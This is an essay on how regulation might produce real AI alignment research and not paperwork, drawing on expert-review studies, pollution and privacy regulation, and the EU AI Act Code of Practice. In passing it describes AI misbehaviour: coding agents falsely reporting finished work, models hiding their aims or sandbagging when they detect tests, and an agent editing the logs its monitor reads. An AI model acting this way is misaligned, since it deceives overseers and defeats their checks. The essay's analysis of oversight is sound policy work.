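Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, give two reasons why research on the risks of misaligned AI is hard to check. It often involves forecasting how future systems will behave, and there is nothing yet to check the forecasts against. And to detect deception, a researcher has to work out what a model believes and intends.

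Baig and colleagues also measured how much experts agree. An AI model wrote 135 proposals for safety research projects, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals, with four scoring each one from 1 to 5. These four discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair.

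Before the discussions, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, which is about chance. Afterwards, they agreed 49% of the time overall. Agreement rose clearly above chance, to 68%, only when a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion, which happened in fewer than a fifth of the comparisons.

The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. Estimated agreement on these is 77%. A stricter measure, which uses only the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83%. So experts can recognise some large differences in quality, but a regulator would also have to deal with the proposals that Baig and colleagues filtered out.

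In the recorded discussions, 17% of the researchers' disagreements arose because one of them had misread the proposal, which a more careful review would fix. More reading time won't settle the 23% that came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, or the 21% that came from different views of how to weigh importance, novelty and the chance of success.

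*TASTE* probably understates how well expert review can work. A reader of the LessWrong post on the study calculated that the judges had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. Some judges were also assessing work outside their specialty. A regulator could give specialists several weeks, and they would often be reviewing finished research, with results that someone could try to reproduce. Even so, a regulator would be rash to base a large fine on a judgment that ten people in the field could barely agree on.

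AI models weren't ready to take over the job either. The best model Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' preferred proposal in 60% of the pairs, and the others did no better than chance. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on a related task, using 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions. Reviewers' soundness scores were the answer key. On average, the models approved weak proposals 74% of the time. Stricter prompts mostly made them reject more good proposals instead.

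### Safety scores that measure something else

A regulator who can't grade the research might grade the model instead, using a benchmark, a standard set of scored test questions. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues compared safety benchmark scores with general capability across dozens of models and found that more capable models scored higher on many of the benchmarks. A developer could therefore report progress on safety by training a more capable model, without doing any safety research.

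Such a benchmark still has value, because users are better off when a model makes fewer false statements, even if the reason is that it knows more. But a legal duty based on it would reward the developer for work it was going to do anyway, and could even draw effort from alignment towards capability. Ren and colleagues wanted safety research to have goals that researchers could separate from general improvements in capability.

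A later paper, *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), examines benchmarks that test whether a model recognises danger in a picture. For example, when a user asks how to launch a kite, the right answer depends on whether the picture shows a safe place to do it. In a small hand-labelled sample, Qwen3.5-2B warned or refused in 75% of the unsafe scenes and 67% of the safe ones. Another small model, LFM2.5-VL-3B, did so in 23% of the unsafe scenes and 27% of the safe ones. With only 24 and 22 pairs of scenes, neither gap is distinguishable from chance. Counting only the warnings in unsafe scenes would make Qwen3.5-2B look much safer, when it may just warn more often.

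That result is narrow because it covers only two very small models. The broader gap is in tests for tasks without a single verifiable solution, such as giving research advice. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has called for benchmarks that cover such tasks. TASTE is an early attempt at one, and it uses the preferences of ten people as its answer key.

### When a written justification leads to research

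However, a duty to write can prompt research, as in the earlier example of a developer that tests its monitor only because it has to justify relying on it. Coglianese and Crum argue that a management-based rule can also force AI firms to define harms that were vague before. In such cases k is negative, and a stricter duty produces more research.

Coglianese and Crum give a possible example from self-driving cars. In Arizona in 2018, a car's software detected a woman crossing a dark road 5.6 seconds before the car killed her, but couldn't tell whether she was a pedestrian, a cyclist or something else. The human driver was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's safety plan might have led to more testing at night. Nobody can know whether it would have, but a reviewer can find such a gap by reading the plan, though only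 the company can run the missing tests.

Whether a duty to plan leads to improvements depends a good deal on what the firm expects to find. Coglianese and Lazer separate the decision to look for improvements from the decision to adopt them. Some firms don't look because they expect the search to cost more than it gains them, but they would adopt the improvements if they found them. For these firms, a duty to plan is enough. Massachusetts based a law on toxic chemicals on this idea, requiring firms to study alternatives but not to use them. The same is probably true of some alignment problems. A coding agent that falsely reports that it has finished its work annoys customers, so a developer forced to measure the problem has a commercial reason to fix it.

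Other discoveries are expensive. A developer that finds signs that its model is concealing its aims may have to postpone a release by months. Coglianese and Lazer use a small calculation to show how this can discourage a firm from looking. Suppose planning has a 10% chance of revealing a change worth $1 million to the firm. Planning is then worth $100,000 on average, so the firm will plan if it costs less than that. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning reveals a measure that helps only the public, and that the regulator then makes the firm spend $2 million on it. The average value of planning falls to minus $100,000, so the firm is better off not planning.

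If the law still requires the firm to look for flaws, the firm has a reason to treat the plan as paperwork and look where it expects to find nothing. In the two-task model, this amounts to lowering p₂, possibly below zero. A strict duty to fix every flaw could therefore lead developers to search less for flaws, unless the regulator can also see how they searched.

Regulators can partly solve this by choosing some of the questions themselves, so that developers can't avoid the awkward ones. But such a duty is hard to word. Coglianese and Lazer warn that inspectors can't enforce vague criteria consistently, while very detailed ones remove the flexibility that justified a management-based rule. "Test appropriately for deception" is too vague, and a required score on a named test gives the developer a reason to train for the test. A better duty would require the developer to state a claim that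 an experiment could refute, and let the developer design the experiment. The US Food and Drug Administration does something comparable for food processors. It publishes detailed guidance that isn't binding, but a firm that uses other safety measures must show scientifically that they work. Coglianese and Lazer caution that firms may come to treat the guidance as compulsory.

The reader of the justification also has to be able to judge the reasoning. Coglianese and Lazer cite US meat inspectors who could check whether a plant was following its safety plan but not whether the plan was any good. Judging the reasoning may be less difficult for AI than the TASTE results suggest. An official can notice, without ranking research projects, that a developer claims its monitor catches sabotage but has never tested the monitor against a model trying to evade it. Specialists who disagree about which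 project is most promising could probably agree that this test is missing.

Finally, whoever writes the justification must be able to get the experiment done, which is harder under sectoral rules. A company that supplies software to hospitals may discover, while filling in a health regulator's form, that nobody knows how often the underlying model invents a drug dose. The company can test its own product but must ask the developer about the model. If the developer answers a hundred such requests with the same standard document, it has done more paperwork and no more research. The developer might run the experiment if a large enough customer refused to buy without the result.

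## What regulation produced in other industries: research, records or both

Regulators of factories, workplaces and personal data have relied on firms' own plans and self-assessments for decades, so researchers have been able to compare what firms wrote with what they did next. Most of these studies are about conduct, such as how much a plant pollutes or whom an employer promotes. Only a few, mainly by environmental economists, are about research spending and inventions. Those few are more relevant to alignment, because much of it needs methods that nobody has found yet, while a developer can improve some of its conduct with methods it already has.

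### Equal-opportunity offices and diversity training

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist who studied American employment law, did much to develop the idea of symbolic compliance, in which an organisation adopts the visible forms a law requires without changing the conduct it targets. According to *Organizations and Law*, a guide to Edelman's articles from the podcast Talking About Organizations, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not clearly define it. Employers had to work out for themselves what compliance meant. *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (Edelman, 1992) used a national survey of 346 organisations to study how they created visible signs of compliance, such as equal-opportunity offices and written rules. These let an employer show respect for the law while its managers kept much of their freedom.

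Edelman later described a further stage, called legal endogeneity, in which regulated firms come to largely decide what a vague law means. Compliance staff are often the first to interpret the law, and many treat it as a risk of lawsuits that their employer needs to reduce. The policies and procedures they write spread from firm to firm, and judges and officials get used to seeing them and start to accept them as proof of compliance. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) applies this account to privacy law.

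The 1992 survey covers the adoption of these structures and doesn't settle whether discrimination fell. An office set up for show might still do some good. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) tested this in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* They combined federal workforce data from 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 with a survey of the employers' practices, and looked for changes in the share of managers who were white women, black women or black men.

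Diversity training and performance reviews that graded managers on diversity did the least. Mentoring and networking had modest effects. The broadest gains came where employers made particular people responsible for the result, such as a diversity committee or full-time staff. Training and mentoring also worked better in those workplaces.

The employers chose their own measures, so some of those that appointed diversity staff may have been about to change anyway. Still, the finding fits poorly with a simple view of symbolic compliance, because a committee seems at least as symbolic as a training course. Kim, Kalev and Dobbin suggest that the ineffective programmes treat managers as the source of the problem, while task forces and recruitment drives involve them in finding solutions. Dobbin, Schrage and Kalev followed 816 private workplaces over 32 years and found that formal personnel reforms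 did more good when diversity managers or federal regulators monitored the employer.

### Privacy officers and the engineers they advise

Waldman found much the same symbols in technology companies. Waldman interviewed engineers, lawyers, privacy staff and software vendors, and attended their conferences and webinars. In-house lawyers and privacy staff at three large US companies said checklists were a common tool. A former Google employee remembered a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". In earlier interviews, Waldman (2018) found that many engineers made privacy decisions case by case and often put speed and efficiency first, even where the privacy office had more ambitious ideas.

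Outside assessments could also become symbolic. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, requires companies that settle privacy cases to submit an independent assessment about every two years. Waldman examined Google's first assessment, which covered six months from October 2011. The assessor concluded, in words that closely followed the FTC's order, that Google had a process for identifying privacy risks. It cited Google's own answers to its questions as the evidence, whereas an auditor would have examined the evidence independently. Redactions in the public copy may hide some further checks, but the report cites a statement by Google's management as its basis for approving the company's privacy controls.

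Waldman's interviews are good evidence of how a duty to protect people becomes a duty to fill in a form. They are weaker evidence of how often that happens, because Waldman met many of the interviewees at industry events and had no measure of how well each company protected its users.

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan reached a more hopeful conclusion from interviews with privacy officers. The nine Americans they interviewed, all recognised leaders in the field, treated the law as a minimum, and several described themselves as stewards of their customers' data. Their book *Privacy on the Ground* (2015) compared the United States with four European countries. Companies in the US and Germany had the strongest privacy practices, although the law in both was relatively vague. Companies in France and Spain, where the rules were more detailed, leaned towards routine compliance.

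Their explanation is based on the privacy officer's position inside the company. If the law requires the officer to register each customer database with the authorities, management can give that job to a clerk. But if the law requires reasonable protection, and a regulator keeps bringing cases that extend what "reasonable" means, only someone who follows the regulator closely can tell the board what new requirements may come next year. An officer who can do this has an argument for a larger budget and a say in product design before launch.

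Edelman and Waldman criticise vague law for leaving companies to decide what it means, which Bamberger and Mulligan consider a strength. Whether this helps probably depends on how the regulator responds. If the FTC accepts a company's description of its own privacy programme, the company can safely define its duty as whatever it already does. If the FTC keeps rejecting such descriptions, the vagueness puts the company at risk. The findings also depend on who was interviewed. Bamberger and Mulligan spoke to leading privacy officers, who have good reason to describe their influence generously, while Waldman spoke to engineers, whose work privacy officers influenced less.

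### What safety departments do all day

Research on workplace accidents makes a distinction similar to the one between alignment work and compliance paperwork. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, use "safety work" for activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as audits and training records, and "the safety of work" for the actual prevention of injury. They argue that safety work is primarily a performance. It may prevent injuries, but evidence that the work was done is used in place of evidence of safety, which is extremely difficult to measure.

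Rae and Provan think the performance has some use. Without any safety work, an organisation couldn't convince others that it was doing enough to be allowed to carry on with its main business. Inspections and reports also help people make sense of a risk they can't see. An AI developer's safety documents could serve both purposes, and its staff might sincerely value them even if they learned nothing new about the model.

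Rae and Provan's paper proposes a model but doesn't test it. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) studied safety staff at work and found that they concentrated on administrative tasks and on demonstrating safety to others. Organisational factors made it harder for them to work on physical safety. The staff often couldn't say what a task was for, and line managers' objectives took priority over their advice. An ethnography can't show how common these problems are, but this one illustrates the drawbacks of leaving safety to a separate department.

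### Chemical plants with and without a legal duty to plan

Pollution is easier to measure than discrimination, privacy or accidents that didn't happen. Since 1987 US factories above a certain size have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whose Toxics Release Inventory lets researchers compare thousands of plants. Two studies used it to evaluate schemes in which each firm set its own plan. The schemes, one voluntary and one required by law, had different results.

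The voluntary scheme was Responsible Care, which the US chemical industry's trade association created in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members adopted six codes with over 100 management practices. The codes required continuous waste reduction but set no amount, so a firm could comply by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each year the firm assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Nobody outside the firm had to verify its assessment, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

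King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), followed 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much pollution was normal for a plant of a given size in each year and each narrow branch of the industry, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

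Firms in Responsible Care were dirtier than normal for their branch of the industry when the scheme began, and in the main analysis they then improved more slowly than firms outside it. A stricter analysis, which removes fixed differences between firms, found no significant effect either way, but it relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore hesitate to say that Responsible Care made its members worse, though they are more confident that it didn't make them better. One alternative explanation they consider is that members reported their pollution more carefully at the start.

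Over the same ten years the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. The cuts sped up after Responsible Care began, but among non-members rather than members. King and Lenox suggest that the scheme turned the attention of campaigners and officials towards firms that hadn't joined. Membership also gave a firm some protection, since after an accident it could point out that it had followed accepted practice, and this protection was worth most to firms that expected accidents.

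In the 1990s, fourteen states adopted laws like the Massachusetts law on studying alternatives to toxic chemicals. The laws set no target and didn't require any particular technology. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared just over 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without these laws. Plants subject to the laws cut their total releases by more and were more likely to prevent pollution at the source, so they had done more than write plans.

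Plants report their own figures, so a fall in reported pollution could mean only that they are reporting less of it. To check for this, Bennear examined whether plants subject to the laws reported fewer chemicals. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* estimates that state pollution-prevention programmes cut releases by about 12%, but notes that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on how well regulators can verify them. Total pounds is also a flawed measure, because a plant can cut its total while switching to a lighter but more poisonous chemical.

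How much a plan reduces pollution depends heavily on what the plant does with it. *The Impact of Pollution Prevention* (2015) found that the average project to reduce pollution at the source cut releases of the targeted chemical by 9% to 16%. Changing the raw materials brought a large reduction, while better inventory control had no detectable effect. An official who only counted projects would have given both equal credit.

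The improvement under the state planning laws seems to have faded after some years, perhaps because plants made the cheap changes first. A duty to look for problems is most useful while some are still easy to find. A developer that has never measured how often its model falsely reports finishing a task may find a lot in its first serious search. By its tenth annual plan, it will probably find much less, unless research has produced better ways to look.

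The two schemes aren't perfectly comparable. Firms chose to join Responsible Care, while states imposed the planning laws, and those states may also have been tougher on polluters in other ways. But both schemes let firms choose their own methods and targets, so that freedom can't explain why only one scheme worked. The more likely reason is that a state could check a plan and enforce the duty to make one.

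### What happens when the inspector leaves

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied enforcement at US industrial plants under the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some of the plants had committed to audit themselves. Those plants were more likely to keep their commitment if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can make use of a firm's willingness to behave well but can't replace enforcement.

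Inspection and threats therefore had different effects. A plant that promises to audit itself to end an official's threats has what it wanted once the official goes away. Where regulators already visit often, a plant that volunteers can expect them to notice if it doesn't follow through. The record of poor compliers is more discouraging, since governments most want to reform these firms.

In *Out of Site Out of Mind*, Gallo, Lynch and Tomy studied corporate monitors, outsiders whom a company accepts on site after the authorities catch it breaking the law. Companies had 18% to 25% fewer violations while the monitor was there, but the effect disappeared after the monitor left. Gallo and colleagues also used machine learning to estimate changes in each firm's ethics and compliance norms, and those changes didn't last either. Monitors mostly go to firms with more severe violations, so a better-behaved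 company might have kept its new habits longer.

Firms also run their own inspection systems, with lists of duties, assigned responsibilities and follow-up of problems. Coglianese and Nash (2021) reviewed the research on these systems and found some evidence of fewer violations, but the effects were modest. They concluded that compliance also depends on things a checklist can't provide, including managers' attitudes and the organisation's culture.

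The nuclear power industry is the most encouraging case of self-regulation. The political scientist Joseph Rees credits the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an association of US nuclear plant operators, with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox contrast it with Responsible Care. The institute had few members, and they competed less than chemical firms because the government regulated their business in other ways. It could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and twice showed the commission its assessment of a member. In one of those cases, the commission ordered a shutdown.

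There are also few leading AI developers, which would make a similar association easier to run. But they compete much harder than electricity companies with fixed territories did, and a forced delay at one developer would help its rivals. Members might therefore hide problems from each other unless a public regulator could inspect all of them.

### Whether regulation leads to research

In *Environmental Regulation and Innovation*, Jaffe and Palmer (1997) asked whether US manufacturing industries did more research when environmental rules cost them more. They compared each industry with itself over time. A 1% rise in compliance costs was followed by a rise of about 0.15% in research and development (R&D) spending. They found little evidence that patent applications rose.

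The missing patents could mean that firms kept their discoveries secret, made improvements too small to patent, or spent the money on engineering that brought them into compliance without producing anything new. The R&D figures cover all of an industry's research, so they don't show which of these happened.

Patents for environmental technology look more responsive. *Determinants of Environmental Innovation in US Manufacturing Industries* (Brunnermeier and Cohen, 2003) found that these patents increased when industries spent more on controlling pollution between 1983 and 1992, but that more inspection and enforcement of existing rules brought no additional innovation. Inspections can make a plant keep its promises, as Short and Toffel found, without giving it a reason to innovate.

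The form of a rule can also determine what engineers try to invent. *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp, 2003) studied scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the smoke of coal-fired power plants. Before 1990, US rules required new plants to install scrubbers, typically ones that removed 90% of the sulphur. The 1990 law instead created a limited number of tradable permits to emit sulphur dioxide, so a plant that removed more could sell the permits it no longer needed.

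Suppose a plant's coal would release 100,000 tons of sulphur dioxide a year without a scrubber. A 90% scrubber leaves 10,000 tons and a 95% scrubber leaves 5,000. Under the old rule, the owner earned nothing by removing the extra 5,000 tons, but anything that made a 90% scrubber cheaper to run saved money at once. If permits sold for $150 a ton, removing the extra 5,000 tons would earn the owner $750,000 a year.

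Popp's results fit this logic. Scrubber patents peaked before permit trading began, so the old rule led to plenty of research, but mainly into lowering operating costs. Patents under the 1990 law raised the share of sulphur that scrubbers removed. A fixed pass mark on a safety test could similarly lead developers to look for ways to reach the same score at lower cost. To reward each further improvement, a regulator needs to measure safety as reliably as tons of sulphur dioxide.

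The best-known attempt to force an industry to invent is the US law on car exhaust. In 1970 Congress required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburnt fuel) by 90% for the 1975 models, and nitrogen oxides by 90% for the 1976 models. No carmaker had a system ready that could meet these limits. A carmaker could face a penalty of up to $10,000 for each car it sold that failed the standard, which was more than most new cars cost.

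The carmakers asked for more time. The EPA refused, but after a court told it to reconsider, it postponed the full standards for a year and set weaker interim ones. Even these led carmakers to fit most 1975 cars with catalytic converters, a major new technology that turns much of the pollution into less harmful gases. Congress allowed further delays and relaxed the target for nitrogen oxides, so cars met the original limits for the other pollutants only in about 1980 and 1981, years after the deadline.

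But the carmakers were building on an existing invention. The engineer Eugene Houdry had patented a catalytic converter in the 1950s. A major obstacle was the lead in petrol, which ruined the catalyst, and the EPA required filling stations to sell unleaded petrol. The law gave carmakers a reason to develop a known idea, which is a much different task from discovering a principle that nobody understands.

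Even a good measure doesn't remove the temptation to cheat. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars had software that could recognise an emissions test and reduce emissions during it. In normal driving, some of the cars sold in the United States emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped uncover this by measuring exhaust on the road, which the official test didn't do.

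Regulation can also reduce research by making growth less profitable. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) studies French labour laws, many of which apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. The share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below that size. A firm with 49 employees has less reason to develop a better product if selling more of it would mean hiring a fiftieth employee. In the paper's model, the laws act like a tax of about 2.5% on profits and lower innovation across the economy by about 5.4%.

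The lost innovation was mostly incremental, because a firm with a radical idea can gain enough from it to justify growing past the size threshold. French labour law was never meant to direct research, so the study measures how the burden of regulation affects innovation, not the effect of a rule that makes a particular discovery valuable. An AI law could have both effects, drawing money towards research on deception while its reporting duties discourage a small developer from growing large enough to do that research.

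### One general regulator or several

None of these studies was designed to compare one general regulator with several sector regulators. Bamberger and Mulligan come closest, because US and European privacy law differ in this way. The US has separate laws for areas such as health records, finance and children's data, alongside the FTC's general power over unfair and deceptive business practices. The European countries each had a general data protection law. Companies had strong privacy practices under the mixed American design and Germany's general law, but weaker ones under the general laws of France and Spain. In this sample of only five countries, how the regulator behaved mattered more than whether the law was horizontal. However, the evidence comes from interviews, and German and Spanish companies differ in many ways besides their privacy rules.

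The evidence from the EPA is about one agency regulating several industries or several kinds of pollution. In 1998 it issued a rule that combined air and water standards for pulp and paper mills, partly to reduce the burden of complying with them separately. Gray and Shadbegian evaluated the rule using data on about 150 mills from 1991 to 2009. Chloroform releases fell by almost exactly the 99% the EPA had predicted. Reductions in toxic air pollution were smaller than predicted and not always statistically significant. Because the same agency wrote both halves of the rule, the study can't show what two separate regulators would have achieved.

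*Retrospective Analyses Are Hard* looked at the EPA's standards for toxic air pollution in several industries. Pulp and paper mills reduced their emissions, though by less than the agency had projected. Petroleum refineries, drug manufacturers and makers of wood furniture cut emissions little or no further in response to the rules. Results varied this much under one agency and one statute, so a horizontal AI law could be just as uneven, and an average across all industries would hide the differences.

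### How far the comparison carries

In most cases where firms changed their conduct, outsiders could measure the outcome, an inspector had power over the firm, a named person was responsible for the result, and the firm could choose its own method. None of these was enough alone. Responsible Care left the method open and made chief executives sign the self-assessments, and the EPA published figures on the outcome, but nobody used those figures to penalize members that failed to improve.

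Legislators can fairly easily let AI developers choose their own methods and require them to name a safety officer, but both are also easy to fake. In the study of diversity measures, the people responsible for results could work with the managers who did the hiring. The equivalent at an AI developer is someone who can get an experiment run, or delay a training run until the experiment is finished. A safety officer who only signs reports would be closer to the staff in Provan and colleagues' study.

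Credible inspection of alignment research is possible but harder than inspecting a chemical plant, because the inspector has to judge the research itself. A chemical inspector can sample a chimney without understanding how the plant designed its process. The study of corporate monitors also suggests that one thorough visit won't have a lasting effect, particularly as developers release new models several times a year.

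Above all, alignment lacks a measurable outcome. The comparison with pollution works reasonably well for failures that researchers can count, such as a coding model's false reports of success. A regulator could publish failure rates, vary the tasks and reward each improvement. But hidden misbehaviour has no agreed unit. King and Lenox could add up different chemicals because the EPA had already ranked them, but nobody knows how to weigh flattering answers against a concealed attempt at sabotage.

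The problem is probably worse for AI than the Volkswagen case suggests. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognised the test, so investigators could look for it and prosecutors could charge the people responsible. A model might learn to behave differently under test without anyone at the company intending it. Penalties would deter the company from cheating, but its researchers would still need a way to find out what the model does when it isn't being tested.

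The evidence is therefore much stronger on why companies produce paperwork than on how to make them discover something. Offices, audits and self-assessments became symbolic in several unrelated industries, and AI developers have no obvious protection against the same pressures. Where regulation succeeded, it mostly got firms to adopt known remedies they had been slow to use. A duty to plan could lead a developer to apply a published training method it had neglected, much as the state laws led plants to change their raw materials. Only the studies of scrubbers and car exhaust show regulation directing engineers towards new technology, and in both cases the regulator could measure the emissions.

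The chemical industry had to report measurements before most plants had to write plans, and AI law may be worth designing in the same order. Plants had to report their toxic releases from 1987, before most of the state planning laws came into force, so the plans could aim to reduce a figure that was already reported. If an AI law required plans first, developers would choose their own figures. The law could instead start by requiring developers to give outside researchers the access and computing time to develop better measures of deception and sabotage, which would itself be alignment work.

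## The EU rule that developers must keep up with the state of the art in safety

The EU has required both plans and measurements from developers. For the most capable models, its AI Act requires testing that reflects the "state of the art", so the duty becomes stricter as safety research improves. The Act doesn't set a score for a model to reach, because any fixed test would soon be out of date. Whether this leads to more research depends on who raises the standard and what happens to a developer that does.

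### Which developers the Act binds

Article 53 applies to general-purpose models, with exceptions for some open-source ones. The developer must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give downstream firms information about the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Apart from the copyright policy, these are mainly requirements to produce records. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, lists the headings in the EU's standard form for the documentation. They include technical specifications, training method, data and energy use, but not how often the model makes things up, so a supplier of hospital software couldn't learn about invented drug doses from the form.

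Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, counts four: evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The evaluation must use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", according to the text of the Act on the Future of Life Institute's website, and must include adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. It is hard for a protocol to be both standardised and state of the art, because researchers have often found a better one by the time it becomes standard.

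The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Under Article 51, which Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* reproduces, the Commission must amend the threshold when technology makes it outdated. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would be covered, but warned in July 2025 that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. A standard that a dozen leading companies set for each other would then also apply to developers with hardly any safety researchers.

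### What signing the Code of Practice does

Article 55 is short, and the safety and security chapter of a Code of Practice fills in the details. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from developers, civil society and other specialists, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers subject to Article 55 must comply with it either way.

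According to the European Parliament's research service, only harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, can give developers a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume they comply with the Act. CSET overstated the Code's legal effect by writing that signatories get this presumption. By October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that the 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to give a code "general validity". The Code, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, states that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

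The practical benefits of signing are clearer. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission promises to focus enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the Code. Developers that don't sign must show compliance another way, for instance with a gap analysis comparing their measures with the Code's. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* points out that the Code also informs how the Commission judges non-signatories' methods, so a developer can't entirely avoid it by refusing to sign. A signatory may withdraw at any time.

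*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by the European Commission, lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta said it wouldn't sign and isn't on the list, and neither are the leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek. The total overstates how many companies have taken on new safety duties, because developers without a systemic-risk model can also sign.

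### The ten commitments

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the full text, which has ten commitments. The last column of the table applies the earlier test of whether the work would change the model, or what people know about it, even if no official read the result.

| Commitment | What the developer must do | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Framework | Write, follow and update a plan for managing systemic risks | Mostly records |
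| 2. Risk identification | List the risks and describe how each could happen | Both |
| 3. Risk analysis | Test the model, estimate the harm and monitor the model after release | Mostly research |
| 4. Acceptance decision | Set limits on risk and go ahead only within them | Records, though a release may depend on research |
| 5. Safety mitigations | Make the model and its safeguards safe enough | Research or known methods, as the developer chooses |
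| 6. Security mitigations | Protect the model against theft | Mostly known engineering |
| 7. Model report | Justify the decision to the AI Office | Both |
| 8. Responsibilities | Put people in charge and give them resources | Records, and resources that could pay for research |
| 9. Serious incidents | Report incidents and investigate their causes | Both |
| 10. Documentation | Keep files and sometimes publish summaries | Records |

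Even an excellent framework, the developer's written plan, can fail to change what the developer does, but some of its required contents are hard to produce without research. The developer must estimate when it will have a model that reaches the next level of risk, and state its assumptions. It must also choose points during development at which staff will run quick tests. At least once a year it must review the framework and record any occasions when it didn't follow it.

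Every signatory must consider four risks, whatever its customers care about: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the chapter lists misalignment, deception and power-seeking among its possible causes. A health regulator assessing a note-taking tool has little reason to ask about any of this, so the horizontal law covers a subject that sector rules would probably miss.

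The developer must then write scenarios. For example, a coding agent that works on the company's own systems might edit the logs its monitor reads. This scenario is only a page of text, but it gives testers a specific behavior to test for.

The chapter's rules on testing create its strongest demand for research. Evaluations must be "at least state-of-the-art" and include an open-ended search for unexpected behaviour. Testers must minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for example by detecting that it is being tested and deliberately doing badly. No company can buy a reliable method for this, so a developer that takes the duty seriously has to work on one.

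The chapter also makes last-minute testing harder to defend. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations and requires enough computing power and engineering help to repeat them. Testers need suitable access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal workings and a version with the fewest safeguards. Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless it qualifies for an exemption or the developer can't find anyone suitable. After release, the developer must give some outside evaluators free access and normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. These evaluators could use that access to develop better tests as well as run existing ones.

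### Who decides that a risk is acceptable

Under the fourth commitment, a developer may proceed only if it finds the model's systemic risks acceptable by criteria it sets itself. For the four named risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, and it may add measures of what the model tends to do. It must also leave a safety margin in case testers failed to draw out an ability or someone gets around a safeguard.

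This gives developers a reason to do research beyond the two in the earlier two-task model, which were customer demand and conscience. If a company can't release a profitable model until it has evidence that a safeguard works, that evidence is very valuable. A capability test may be enough while a model is too weak to do much harm. As models improve, developers can no longer rely on that weakness and need evidence about the model's behaviour or its safeguards. Demand for alignment work should therefore rise with capability, provided that the AI Office rejects weak justifications.

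Requiring developers to set the tiers beforehand only partly prevents them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release, the protection CSET sees in the rule. A developer may revise its framework if it explains the change, and the deadline for confirming the framework can be as late as two weeks before the model goes on the market. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) makes the broader criticism that developers also choose what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as choices. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

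### Mitigations a developer can choose from

Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations that are "appropriate" and robust enough against attack. Several of its eight examples are familiar, such as filtering training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests and releasing it first to vetted users. A competent developer can do all of these with existing methods.

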